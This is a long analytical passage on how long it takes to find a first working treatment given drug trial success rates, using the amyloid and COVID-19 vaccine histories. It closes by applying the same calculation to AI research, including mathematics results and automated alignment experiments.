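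The estimate can also put the end of the wait too late, because 49 of the 102 drugs were follow-on drugs, which came after the first drug of their kind. For the 53 that were first in their class, the median initiation year was 1978, which implies a typical wait of about 34 years.

### Failed attempts or unready science

McNamee and colleagues favour the view that the 34-year wait happened because nobody knew enough to try, rather than because companies tried and failed for decades. None of the 102 drugs won approval before its field was mature, and 73 didn't enter trials until then. Those 73 spent an average of 8.5 years in trials, compared with 11.5 years for the 29 that started earlier.

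Both findings are weaker than they look. All the drugs won approval within the same five years, so a drug that entered trials early, before its field was mature, could be in the sample only if its development was slow. The curve also fits poorly when papers on a target are still multiplying, which Cleary and colleagues give as one reason they had to leave some targets out. The analysis might therefore be missing drugs that were approved while their fields were young and should count as exceptions.

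McNamee and colleagues write that they don't know how many earlier failures came from immature science, and that their data don't establish a cause. But they cite their group's previous work on antibodies, gene therapies and drugs made from genetic material, in which the programmes that began early in each technology all failed. If that pattern is general, unready science and attrition are partly the same thing, because companies often learn that the science isn't ready when a trial fails.

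Failures and other delays account for roughly 3 to 11 years, depending on when a drug first became possible. If no drug could have worked until the field matured, that leaves 11 of the 36 years. The successful drug spent about 8 of those in trials, so failures and other delays account for about 3. If a drug was possible as soon as researchers had identified the target, subtracting 8 years of trials and 3 to 6 years of laboratory work from the 22-year median leaves 8 to 11 years.

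If each programme has a 6.7% chance of approval and companies start 1.4 to 1.9 programmes a year, the overlap formula gives a delay of 8 to 11 years before the successful programme starts. That is plausible for one target, so the estimate passes this check, but almost any result between 3 and 11 years would have passed too. A better test needs a history that includes the failed programmes.

### Amyloid: the failures

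Amyloid-beta is a protein fragment that forms clumps, called plaques, in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Researchers identified it in 1984. In the 1990s they showed that certain rare mutations affecting it cause the disease at a young age, and the idea that amyloid drives Alzheimer's became the leading theory. Yassine (2026) recounts in *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?* that many of the largest drug companies then adopted the same strategy of reducing amyloid production or removing amyloid.

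Elan's AN1792, a vaccine meant to make the immune system attack amyloid, had cleared plaques in mice before it entered human trials in 2000. In January 2002, Elan and its partner Wyeth stopped giving it because some patients had developed brain inflammation, which eventually affected 18 of the 300 people who received the vaccine in Phase II. Autopsies years later showed that some patients had lost almost all their plaques and had still progressed to severe dementia.

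The companies blamed the vaccine and kept the theory. Their next drug, bapineuzumab, was a ready-made antibody that would attack amyloid without provoking the same immune reaction. This was a serial attempt, since it grew directly out of the vaccine's failure. Most of what followed overlapped:

| Drug | Intended effect | People in the main late trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramiprosate | Stop amyloid from clumping | 1,052 | No clear benefit, 2007 |
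| Tarenflurbil | Make less of the harmful form | 1,684 | No benefit, 2008 |
| Semagacestat | Block an enzyme that makes amyloid | Over 2,600 | Patients got worse, 2010 |
| Bapineuzumab | Remove amyloid (antibody) | 2,452 | No benefit, 2012 |
| Solanezumab | Remove amyloid (antibody) | 2,052, then 2,129 | Missed main goals, 2012 and 2016 |
| Verubecestat | Block another enzyme that makes amyloid | 1,958, then 1,454 | No benefit, 2017; patients got worse, 2018 |
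| Aducanumab | Remove amyloid (antibody) | 3,285 | One of two trials positive, 2019 |
| Gantenerumab | Remove amyloid (antibody) | 1,965 | Missed main goals, 2022 |
| Lecanemab | Remove amyloid (antibody) | 1,795 | Slower decline, 2022 |
| Donanemab | Remove amyloid (antibody) | 1,736 | Slower decline, 2023 |

Some of the overlap was deliberate. Elan and Wyeth began Phase III trials of bapineuzumab in December 2007, before they had the full Phase II results. Those results came in 2008 and missed the main goals, but the Phase III trials went on for another four years. Lilly started Phase III trials of solanezumab in 2009, too early to learn from bapineuzumab's failure in Phase III.

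The failures of 2012 changed the next round of trials. Brain scans of some bapineuzumab participants showed that many had no amyloid build-up to remove, including more than a third of those scanned who lacked the main genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's. Scans that show amyloid in a living brain had existed for only about a decade. The first vaccine trial began before they were available, so researchers could not use them to check that participants had the amyloid the vaccine targeted.

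Lilly then ran a third solanezumab trial, limited to people with mild dementia and confirmed amyloid. This was a true serial attempt, because Lilly designed it in response to the previous failure. It also missed its main goal in 2016. Solanezumab mostly binds to loose amyloid and does little to existing plaques, so later antibody developers focused on clearing plaques, using higher doses and treating people early in the disease.

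Meanwhile, five programmes were testing drugs against beta-secretase, one of the enzymes that make amyloid, and all of them ended between 2017 and 2019. Verubecestat cut the amyloid in patients' spinal fluid by more than 60%, so it reached its target, but patients didn't benefit. The trials overlapped so much that the last few added little information, so together they count as roughly one failure. That failure is informative because it suggests that reducing amyloid production doesn't help people who already have plaques.

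### Amyloid: the approvals and the dispute

Biogen stopped both of its large aducanumab trials in March 2019, after an early analysis predicted they would fail. Seven months later it announced that, in fuller data from one trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit. The FDA's outside advisers opposed approval, but in June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval because the drug reduced plaques. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it was discontinuing the drug.

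A better trial supported lecanemab. The drug grew out of Swedish research on a family with a mutation that, as Yassine explains, makes amyloid more likely to form small clusters called protofibrils. Human trials began in 2010. In Phase II, the drug missed its main goal at 12 months but looked better at 18 months, so its makers continued. Over 18 months in Phase III, patients on lecanemab declined 27% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale of dementia severity. The FDA gave accelerated approval in January 2023 and full approval that July.

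Donanemab followed in July 2024, with a difference of 0.70 points, or 29%. Both drugs can cause brain swelling. Scans showed it in 13% of patients on lecanemab and 24% of those on donanemab, compared with about 2% on placebo. Most patients with swelling had no symptoms, but a few died.

Researchers disagree about whether these drugs end the search. *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues, 2026) combined 17 trials with 20,342 participants in total. Cochrane, which published the review, describes the effects on cognitive decline and dementia severity as "absent or trivial" in its summary, *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer's drugs show no clinically meaningful effect*. The reviewers recommend that research on slowing the disease turn to other mechanisms.

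Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that many Alzheimer's researchers objected to the review's design. The review averaged results across seven antibodies, including several that had already failed. That average is a fair test of the strategy companies pursued for two decades, but much weaker evidence about the two drugs doctors now prescribe.

Those two drugs alone don't settle the matter. Researchers have often suggested that a patient or family would notice a difference of about one or two points on the scale, and neither drug's effect reaches one point. Supporters reply that 27% less decline over 18 months amounts to a delay of about five months, and that the gain could grow with longer treatment. The evidence on longer treatment is also disputed. In November 2026, *Wirkung und Sicherheit von Lecanemab können über fünf Jahre erhalten bleiben* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, 2026) reported that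 lecanemab's benefit may last five years. That same month, *More Evidence That Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drugs Are a Bust* (Simons, 2026) described a study that casts doubt on whether removing amyloid changes the long-term course of the disease. Simons writes for Mad in America, a site critical of psychiatric drugs.

Regulators have also disagreed about lecanemab and donanemab. NEJM Clinician notes that the FDA has approved both, while agencies elsewhere have reached conflicting decisions. BioPharma Dive's *Alzheimer's disease* reports that European regulators rejected donanemab and then reversed their decision. Doctors in Germany had been using both drugs for about a year by November 2026, according to Apotheke Adhoc's *Alzheimer*. The Alzheimer's Society, a British charity, told Clinical Services Journal that such drugs are still worth exploring and improving, but are only one approach among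 several.

### How well the amyloid history fits the calculation

The wait from the first human trial in 2000 was 21 years if aducanumab counts as the first success, and 23 if lecanemab's full approval does. If Nonino and colleagues are right, the wait isn't over. Aducanumab's development took about 10 years and lecanemab's almost 13, so roughly half of the wait had passed before either drug's first human trial.

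Sixteen of the best-known anti-amyloid drugs entered trials between 2000 and about 2014, or about one a year. At that rate the overlap formula gives 24 years, which is very close to the actual time.

The match is partly luck. Companies also tested less prominent anti-amyloid drugs and worked on many other ideas for treating Alzheimer's. At the 4% success rate typical of programmes entering preclinical research, the 1,120 Alzheimer's programmes that began between 1995 and 2014 should have produced about 45 licensed drugs, but they produced a handful at most. The formula gives the right answer only if it includes just a small fraction of the programmes, which is appropriate if most of them failed for shared reasons.

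The history also shows the risk of giving up on a theory. By 2016, several drugs had acted on amyloid without helping patients, which usually means that the theory is wrong. A company that followed that rule would have dropped lecanemab while it was still in Phase II. But the theory doesn't look entirely right either. Gantenerumab reduced plaques by about as much as lecanemab did, compared with placebo, and still missed its goal. In its two trials, patients on the drug declined by 0.31 and 0.19 points less than those on placebo, differences small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps removing amyloid helps a little, and whether a trial succeeds depends on its size, the speed of removal and luck. The earlier formula treats a shared theory as either right or wrong, so it can't describe a case like this.

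### COVID-19 vaccines: many attempts at once

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. By early December, about 50 vaccine candidates were in human trials, according to the World Health Organization. The first volunteer received BioNTech and Pfizer's vaccine on 23 April, and Britain authorised it for emergency use on 2 December, just over seven months later. China and Russia had authorised other vaccines earlier, but without waiting for Phase III results. In the BioNTech and Pfizer vaccine's main trial of about 43,000 people, 8 who received the vaccine caught COVID-19, compared with 162 who received a placebo. The FDA gave it full approval in August 2021, 16 months after the first dose.

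By the end of 2022, a tracker run at McGill University listed about 240 Covid-19 vaccine candidates that had entered trials, of which about 50 had been authorised in at least one country. Many of the other 190 or so were still in trials. Others had little reason to continue once good vaccines were available, because few people would volunteer for a placebo trial and little demand remained, so the candidates without authorisation can't all be counted as failures.

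Some Covid vaccines did fail for scientific reasons. The University of Queensland and its partner CSL abandoned their vaccine in December 2020 because it caused false positives on HIV tests. Merck dropped two candidates in January 2021 after weak immune responses. In June 2021, CureVac's vaccine, which used the same basic technology as BioNTech's, turned out to be only 48% effective.

CureVac's vaccine, which entered trials in June 2020, failed, but the public lost almost no time because other vaccines were being tested at the same time. If the world had tested CureVac's vaccine first and waited for the result before trying another, it would have lost a year.

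Running many candidates at once made it likely that at least one fast programme would succeed, but the winner took only seven months because the programme itself was shortened. BioNTech and Pfizer tested several versions together in Phase I and moved straight into a large trial with the best one. The virus was spreading so fast that enough participants fell ill within months to give a result. Companies built up production before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed the data as they arrived.

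Insuring against failure took only a few candidates, because vaccines have a high success rate. The US government's crash programme, Operation Warp Speed, backed six main candidates. At the 33.4% likelihood of approval that Wong and colleagues found for infectious disease vaccines, six independent attempts have a 91% chance of at least one success. All six eventually won authorisation in at least one country.

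They were not independent, though, because nearly all the leading vaccines taught the immune system to recognise the spike, a protein on the surface of the virus. If that had been the wrong target, most would have failed together, as the anti-amyloid drugs did. Researchers had good reason to trust this target after years of work on two related viruses, SARS and MERS. The technology was also decades old. Scientists first used injected messenger RNA, the genetic material in BioNTech's vaccine, to make proteins in mice in 1990. Counted from that experiment, the vaccine took 30 years to develop, rather than seven months.

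### What case histories can't show

Neither history can confirm the formula. If one programme starts each year and each has a 6.7% chance of approval, about eight in ten searches would end between 11 and 44 years after they began. That range is so wide that amyloid's 21 to 23 years would fit many other assumptions equally well. The two cases are also hardly typical, since one is famous for its failures and the other for its speed.

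Larger samples leave out goals that nobody has reached, such as an HIV vaccine. Researchers first tested one in people in 1987, and several large trials have failed since. After nearly four decades, no regulator has approved one, and none of the medians in this section include that wait.

Leaving out such cases can distort the result badly. For example, in a large group of equally difficult goals, it might take an average of 40 years before a programme that will succeed begins. After 30 years, about 53% of the goals would have such a programme, and the average delay for those would be only 13 years. A study of only those goals would underestimate the delay by two-thirds. To avoid this, researchers would have to list the goals that companies were pursuing in some past year, including the hopeless ones, and follow all of them to the present.

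## Working out which changes would shorten the wait most

Changing one input of the worked example at a time shows how much each kind of improvement would shorten the wait, both for a lone developer and when programmes overlap.

| Change | One programme at a time | One start a year | Twenty starts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 years | 24 years | 10.0 years |
| Phase I success rises from 47% to 75% | 44 | 19 | 9.8 |
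| Phase II success doubles, from 28% to 56% | 31 | 17 | 9.7 |
| Phase III success rises from 55% to 75% | 39 | 20 | 9.8 |
| Phase I takes half as long | 41 | 23 | 9.2 |
| Phase III takes half as long | 49 | 22 | 8.1 |
| Every stage takes half as long | 27 | 20 | 5.4 |

### When to raise success rates and when to save time

Doubling Phase II success saves a lone developer 22 years. With twenty starts a year, it saves less than five months.

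When programmes overlap, the wait consists of the time until a successful programme starts and the time that programme takes. A higher success rate shortens only the first part, and faster trials shorten only the second. In this example, the two parts are equal when about 1.6 programmes start each year. Doubling the success rate saves more time than halving the length of each stage if fewer programmes start, and less if more do.

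The best phase to speed up also depends on whether drug programmes overlap. A developer running one programme at a time goes through Phase I about 15 times for each approval, Phase II seven times and Phase III twice, so cutting a month from Phase I saves about 15 months, while cutting one from Phase III saves about two. When programmes overlap, cutting a month saves the same amount of time in any phase, and Phase III has the most months to cut.

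Raising Phase I success increases the likelihood of approval by 59% but cuts the lone developer's wait by only 17%, because most of the extra candidates spend nearly three years in Phase II and then fail.

Even with many overlapping programmes, a higher success rate saves money. If Phase II success doubles, starting ten programmes a year gives the same ten-year wait as starting twenty did before. At the average trial costs that Conter and Ion used, each year's new programmes then cost about $1.2 billion instead of about $1.7 billion. This may be why IQVIA found, through modelling, that raising success rates usually improves the efficiency of drug research most, though efficiency is a separate matter from how long patients wait.

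If all twenty programmes depend on one or two theories of the disease, the true wait may be closer to the figure in the middle column, or longer.

### Better targets

Choosing a better target helps even when many companies pursue the same one. In the earlier example, forty programmes that shared one theory together had only a 50% chance of producing a drug. Designing better molecules can't raise that figure, but choosing a theory with a 75% chance of being right would raise it to 75%.

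*Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* explains why laboratory research picks so many wrong targets. It assumes that about 100 of the 20,000 human proteins play a causal role in a typical disease. Suppose researchers tested all 20,000 with experiments that detect 80% of the real targets and wrongly flag 5% of the other proteins. They would find 80 real targets and 995 false ones, so about 93% of their discoveries would be wrong.

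Genetic studies of large populations use a much stricter threshold for false positives, typically 5 in 100 million. They also study humans directly. If people who inherit a less active version of a protein rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the protein may prevent or treat that disease.

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, tested whether genetic evidence predicts which drugs succeed. They took 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease from a commercial database. They counted a pairing as supported if research had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar trait, and only 2,166 qualified. Supported pairings were 2.6 times as likely as unsupported ones to get from Phase I to the market. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from a catalogue of conditions caused by single genes.

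In most disease areas, the advantage was largest in Phases II and III, where trials test whether a drug works, and smallest in Phase I. We would expect this pattern if genetics helps developers avoid wrong targets.

If every candidate in the worked example had this advantage, spread evenly over Phases II and III, the lone developer's wait would fall from 53 years to 23. The wait would fall from 24 years to 15 with one start a year, and from 10.0 years to 9.6 with twenty.

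Most of the genetic evidence in the analysis appeared after the programmes had begun, so few companies had used it to choose their targets. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that earlier studies of the same kind leave it unclear how much genetic support would help a company that relied on it in advance. This is less of a worry because many of the genetic studies scan the whole genome at once, and a drug's success can't create a link between a gene and a disease. A drug's success could still influence which of several neighbouring genes researchers credit with the effect. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that support from single-gene diseases predicted later successes.

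The figure of 2.6 is also hard for outsiders to check because it depends on proprietary data. *ct-validation* describes free software that repeats this kind of analysis with public databases.

Genetic evidence doesn't guarantee that a gene will make a good drug target. Minikel and colleagues looked at 645 genes newly linked to type 2 diabetes, and only two were targets of diabetes drugs already on the market. The 2.6-fold advantage applies to targets that companies had already judged good enough for human trials. A typical newly linked gene may be impossible to target with a drug or may have too little effect on the disease.

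The review *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* reports that about 60% of drugs approved in the decade before 2022 had human genetic support. Measuring how much this support improves a drug's chance of approval also requires knowing the share of failed drugs that had it, by the same definition.

Companies have been slow to act on genetic evidence. Minikel and colleagues found genetic support for 4.8% of the pairings in active trials, compared with 4.2% of those that companies had abandoned. If half of all programmes had genetic support, the average likelihood of approval would rise from 6.7% to about 11%. But the few programmes that started from genetic evidence took an average of 13 years to go from discovery to a first trial. Most of the known links date from the past few years, so many of the resulting drugs may not enter trials until the 2030s.

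### AstraZeneca's record

AstraZeneca is the best-known example of a company that changed how it chose projects and then published the results. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviewed its small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 and set out five things to get right: the target, the tissue, the safety, the patient and the commercial potential. BioPharma Dive reports that 2% of the company's projects from that period reached the market, compared with an industry average of 6%, and that safety was the main reason for more than half of the failures.

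The share of candidates that got from preclinical testing to the end of Phase III then rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. That cut the number of candidates needed to get one through Phase III from 25 to about five. PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* puts the industry average at 6%.

There are several reasons not to credit the whole gain to better targets:

- The company changed many things at once. Filipova and colleagues list target validation, patient selection, safety testing, and predictions of how a drug behaves in the body.
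- A company that overhauls its research after an unusually bad period will probably do better afterwards anyway. Merely returning to the industry average would have raised the rate from 4% to 6%.
- Few drugs could get from preclinical testing to the end of Phase III within five years. The 19% must therefore combine the early results of some drugs with the late results of others.
- The figures come from the company's own executives.

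BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that the data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that novel biology would be a better test. This matters most to patients waiting for a first treatment, since their disease may have no established target. Still, a return to the average can't explain such a large gain, and there is no other example of a big company improving so much.

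### Choosing the right patients

A drug can fail because many of the people in its trial could not have benefited from it, as happened with the Alzheimer's patients who turned out to have no amyloid. Companies can avoid this by using a biomarker, a measurable sign such as a tumour mutation, to select patients.

Wong and colleagues compared programmes that selected patients this way with those that didn't, using data from 2005 to 2015. The likelihood of approval was 10.3% with biomarkers and 5.5% without:

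| Stage | With biomarkers | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I success | 44.5% | 34.7% |
| Phase II success | 38.6% | 26.8% |
| Phase III success | 60.2% | 59.0% |
| Likelihood of approval | 10.3% | 5.5% |

(They used the phase-by-phase method here, so these figures are lower than their overall estimate of 13.8%.)

The comparison is uneven because cancer drugs made up 94% of the Phase I programmes with biomarkers but only 47% of those without. Cancer drugs usually do worse than average, so the table understates the gap. Among cancer drugs alone, the likelihood of approval was 10.7% with biomarkers and 1.6% without. At those rates, and with the trial lengths in the worked example, a lone developer would wait 34 years with biomarkers instead of 160 without.

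Biomarkers probably don't cause all of that difference. A company can select patients only if it knows which patients its drug should help, so drugs with a biomarker tend to be the ones whose mechanisms are best understood. These drugs might have done better than average even in unselected patients. Only 123 of the Phase III results came from programmes that used biomarkers, and outside cancer the numbers are too small to mean much.

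The advantage also disappeared when Wong and colleagues widened the definition to include trials trying to find or evaluate a new biomarker. They suggest that such trials may be more likely to fail. The theory behind an unproven biomarker can be wrong, so the evidence supports selecting patients by a marker that already works, not adding markers to trials in general.

Selecting patients can slow a trial down, because hospitals have to test many people to find enough who qualify. It can also make the trial smaller, because an effect is easier to detect when the drug helps most participants. With twenty starts a year, doubling Phase II success shortens the wait by less than five months. If selection delayed the successful drug by more than that, patients would wait longer for a first treatment, although it might suit them better.

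### Early tests that predict results in people

Developers choose drug candidates using laboratory and animal tests, which have become much faster. DNA sequencing, for example, has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research for each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) ask why faster tests haven't made drug research more productive.

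Their explanation depends on predictive validity, which is how well a test ranks candidates in the order that human trials would. They measure it as a correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means a useless test. Their model gives each candidate a test score and a true value in people, both drawn from bell curves with that correlation. Candidates that score above a threshold go forward, and the model calculates what share of them would work in people.

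For example, suppose one candidate in 100 would work, and a company takes forward the top one in 1,000. If the correlation is 0.5, about 23% of the chosen candidates will work. Raising the correlation to 0.6 increases that to about 35%. The company could get the same improvement from the original test by screening ten times as many candidates and taking only the top one in 10,000.

If Phase II success rose in the same proportion, from 28% to about 43%, the lone developer's wait would fall from 53 years to 38.

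Over much of the range Scannell and Bosley studied, a change of 0.1 in the correlation had more effect than a tenfold increase in screening. They point out that most people in the field would consider the first change small, or too small to detect, and the second large. With a very poor test, screening thousands of times more candidates hardly helped.

Adding more tests helps less than using one good test. In a version of the model where one candidate in ten would work, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three tests with correlations of 0.6 together find one for every 70, and more of the candidates they pass are bad. Adding a second test can make the choice worse if it mostly repeats the first test's errors.

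The main weakness of this argument is that developers rarely know the predictive validity of their tests. Measuring it would mean giving people drugs that had failed the test as well as those that had passed. Some evidence exists on how well safety tests predict harm, though. Filipova and colleagues cite an industry analysis in which animal studies missed about half of the harmful effects later seen in people (a sensitivity of 48%). When animal studies found no problem, they were right 86% of the time.

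Scannell and Bosley also suggest, without proving it, that once a reliable laboratory test of drugs for a disease has led to good ones, companies lose interest in that disease, stop using the test, and move to diseases with worse tests. If so, patients with untreated diseases are waiting partly because nobody has a good laboratory test of drugs for those diseases.

### Faster trials and reviews

The main change at the FDA, which Prasad and Makary announced in 2026, is to require one sound trial with confirmatory evidence by default instead of two trials. If a company would otherwise have run its two trials in sequence, dropping one could bring approval forward by 3.8 years, the median length of a Phase III trial. That is a far larger gain than any of the improvements in success rates provides in the last column of the first table.

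Requiring one Phase III trial instead of two saves money but little trial time if the company would have run both at once. A drug with a 90% chance of passing each trial has an 81% chance of passing both, so requiring only one would raise Phase III success from 55% to about 61%. That would cut the lone developer's wait from 53 years to 48, but with twenty starts a year, the wait would fall by less than a month.

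The new default also makes it easier for a useless drug to be approved by chance, unless the confirmatory evidence shows that it doesn't work. If such a drug is approved, patients are still waiting for an effective one. No results yet show how much time the change saves.

Faster reviews can't shorten the wait much, because the review takes only one year in the worked example. If the FDA approved the same drugs instantly, the lone developer's wait would fall from 53 years to 52, and the wait with twenty starts a year would fall from ten years to nine. The FDA has released draft guidance on how companies can use AI in their applications (Roland, 2026), but the guidance doesn't remove any trials.

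Finding participants faster would help more. IQVIA reported that in 2025 the average trial took 16.3 months to enrol participants. If companies halved that time in every phase, the wait would fall by two years with twenty starts a year. The lone developer, who enrols patients for about 24 phases per approval, would save 16 years.

Adaptive trials are another option. Researchers plan from the start to check early results and adjust the trial, for instance by adding participants, dropping a weak dose or concentrating on the patients who seem to benefit. Mahlich, Bartol and Dheban (2021), in *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis*, estimate that adaptive trials could raise Phase III success from 62% to 70–80%, and the overall success rate from 11.8% to 13.4–15.8%.

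These figures are hypothetical. The three researchers, who work for the drug company Janssen, chose a range of Phase III success rates that seemed plausible and calculated the rest. In the worked example, an 18-point gain would cut the lone developer's wait to 40 years, but with twenty starts a year it would save only about two months. Adding participants can keep a good drug from failing because its trial was too small, but it can't make a bad drug work, and it also takes time.

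### Drugs designed with AI

AI could affect success rates by helping to choose the target or by helping to design a molecule for a known target. So far, companies have mostly used it to design molecules for known targets. Roland compared AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at companies of the same kind and size, and found that most of the AI-enabled group used AI for molecule design, typically for known targets.

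In the most recent three years, 75% of these AI-enabled programmes passed Phase I, substantially more than in the comparison group. Phase II success was about the same in both groups, and too few AI-enabled programmes had finished Phase III to analyse. *Digital Alchemy*, a review of AI in drug discovery, quotes a higher Phase I rate of 80% to 90%, compared with 40% to 65% for other drugs.

This pattern makes sense if AI is producing better molecules for the same targets, because Phase I success depends heavily on the molecule, while Phase II success depends more on the target.

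Raising the Phase I success rate shortens the wait only if the Phase II success rate doesn't fall too far. In the worked example, raising Phase I success to 75% cuts the lone developer's wait from 53 years to 44. But if all the extra programmes that passed Phase I then failed in Phase II, the wait would rise to 65 years, because the developer would spend longer on each failure.

Roland reports no drop in Phase II success and considers this encouraging. However, a fall from 28% to about 22% would cancel the whole benefit, and reliably detecting a fall that small would take roughly 800 programmes in each group. Roland describes the AI-enabled group as relatively small, so its Phase II results can't yet show whether AI shortens the wait. The AI-enabled programmes may also have had safer targets than the others, which would make AI look more effective than it is.

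Late-stage results are only beginning to arrive. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked in November 2026, reports that the FDA had not yet approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. Some earlier candidates had failed, including one in Phase I and one in Phase II. Three of the most advanced are:

| Drug | Disease | What AI contributed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped to assess more than 13,000 compounds for a known target | FDA decision due in March 2027 |
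| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | In Phase III, with results expected from late 2028 |
| Rentosertib | Lung scarring (idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis) | Found the target and designed the molecule | In Phase III, with results expected in October 2029 |

In a Phase III trial, 36.5% of patients who took zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% of those who took deucravacitinib, a drug with the same target (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026). Deucravacitinib has been on sale for psoriasis since 2022 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

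Zasocitinib looks like a better drug for a target already shown to work. That is valuable to patients, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a first treatment. The drug is also a doubtful example of AI design. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and its head of research told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

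Rentosertib is the better test because AI chose both its target and its molecule. In a 12-week Phase II trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on placebo. The Phase III trial will follow about 320 patients for a year. Even if it clearly succeeds, it would take many more successful drugs to show that AI chooses better targets than people do.

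## Applying the calculation to AI systems that can be tested quickly

An AI capability, such as answering customers' questions or finding errors in software, also passes through a validation funnel before people rely on it. No regulation defines the stages, but most capabilities go through something like these five:

| Stage | What happens | What counts as passing | Rough retry time |
|---|---|---|---|
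| Research idea | A person or an AI agent proposes a change to how a model learns or works | The idea seems worth an experiment | Minutes to days |
| Training experiment | Researchers train a model with the change, usually a small one | It beats the existing method by more than luck would explain | Half an hour to several weeks |
| Released model | A developer builds the successful changes into a new model | The model is good and safe enough to release | Weeks to months |
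| Product trial | A company tries the model in a product or in its own work | Customers or staff do better with it | Two weeks to nine months |
| Routine use | People rely on it for ordinary tasks | They keep using it | Months |

As with drugs, the calculation needs to know what share passes each stage and how soon another attempt can start.

Suppose one idea in ten passes a test that takes two weeks. A team that tests one idea at a time needs ten attempts on average, or 20 weeks, to find one that passes. A drug developer that tests one candidate at a time, with the same 10% chance of success, would need 39.5 years on average if a success takes eight years and a failure takes three and a half. That is about a hundred times as long, even though the failure rate is the same.

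The time multiplier is higher for the AI team (10) than for the drug developer (about 5), because development of a failed drug tends to stop early, while a failed AI test runs for the full two weeks. Even so, the AI team's total is only 20 weeks, or ten times the two-week test.

### Four thousand mathematics problems

The AI result that looks most like a drug approval rate comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so about 9.3% led to a solution or progress.

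The rate is lower if only complete solutions count. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems, which is close to Chancellor's 6.7% for drugs.

The rate is similar to the one for drugs only by coincidence, because it depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement had a rate of 45%.

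These failures caused almost no delay. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* puts the average computing for most of them at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, all 4,000 problems would take 500 days if run one at a time, or three hours if run all at once.

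The same assumption gives 32 hours of computing for each problem with a result, and 51 for each full solution. The failed attempts may have run longer, since the three-hour average covers only the successes. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. Even if each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total would be no more than about $11,000 per result, compared with about $87 million for an average drug programme.

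Checking was also unusually quick. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Others need a mathematician to read them, which can take much longer than finding the proof.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. Because these failures were correlated, the three withdrawals count as one failure. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

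### Why a second attempt might not help

The 9.3% comes from single attempts at different problems, so it isn't the chance that another attempt at an unsolved problem would succeed. The serial formula requires that chance, which the release doesn't provide.

If every problem had a 9.3% chance of yielding a result on each attempt, ten attempts would produce results on about 62% of them. But if the model could always solve 9.3% of the problems and never solve the rest, ten attempts would still produce results on only 9.3%. The first round would look the same in both cases. The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes, and the problems left after the first round must be harder on average than the original 4,000.

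Repeating the attempts can show whether they are independent. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of open problems on which the research group runs each model four times. A program checks each answer, and a mathematician confirms any solution that the program accepts. If attempts were independent and each had a 9.3% chance of success, a model would solve 32% of the problems in four attempts. A much lower share would mean that the model fails on the same problems every time.

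A better model can change the odds of success, though, which makes an old failure a poor predictor of the next attempt. Unsolved problems don't deteriorate over time, and retrying all of them would cost little compared with a drug trial. This is an advantage over drug development, where a compound that doesn't work will not start working later.

Many announcements of AI results leave out the failures. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten solutions found by an internal model and put the cost of the tokens, the units of text a model processes, at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them.

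### Research ideas and training experiments

The shortest retry times are in AI research itself. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in a model, such as deception. An agent would search the literature, propose a method and train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). At a 10% pass rate, one success would take an average of ten such runs, or about five hours.

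The best of the agents' methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Public tests already existed for all ten behaviours, so the agents could measure their progress without waiting for a person's judgement. Problems without such a test are harder to automate.

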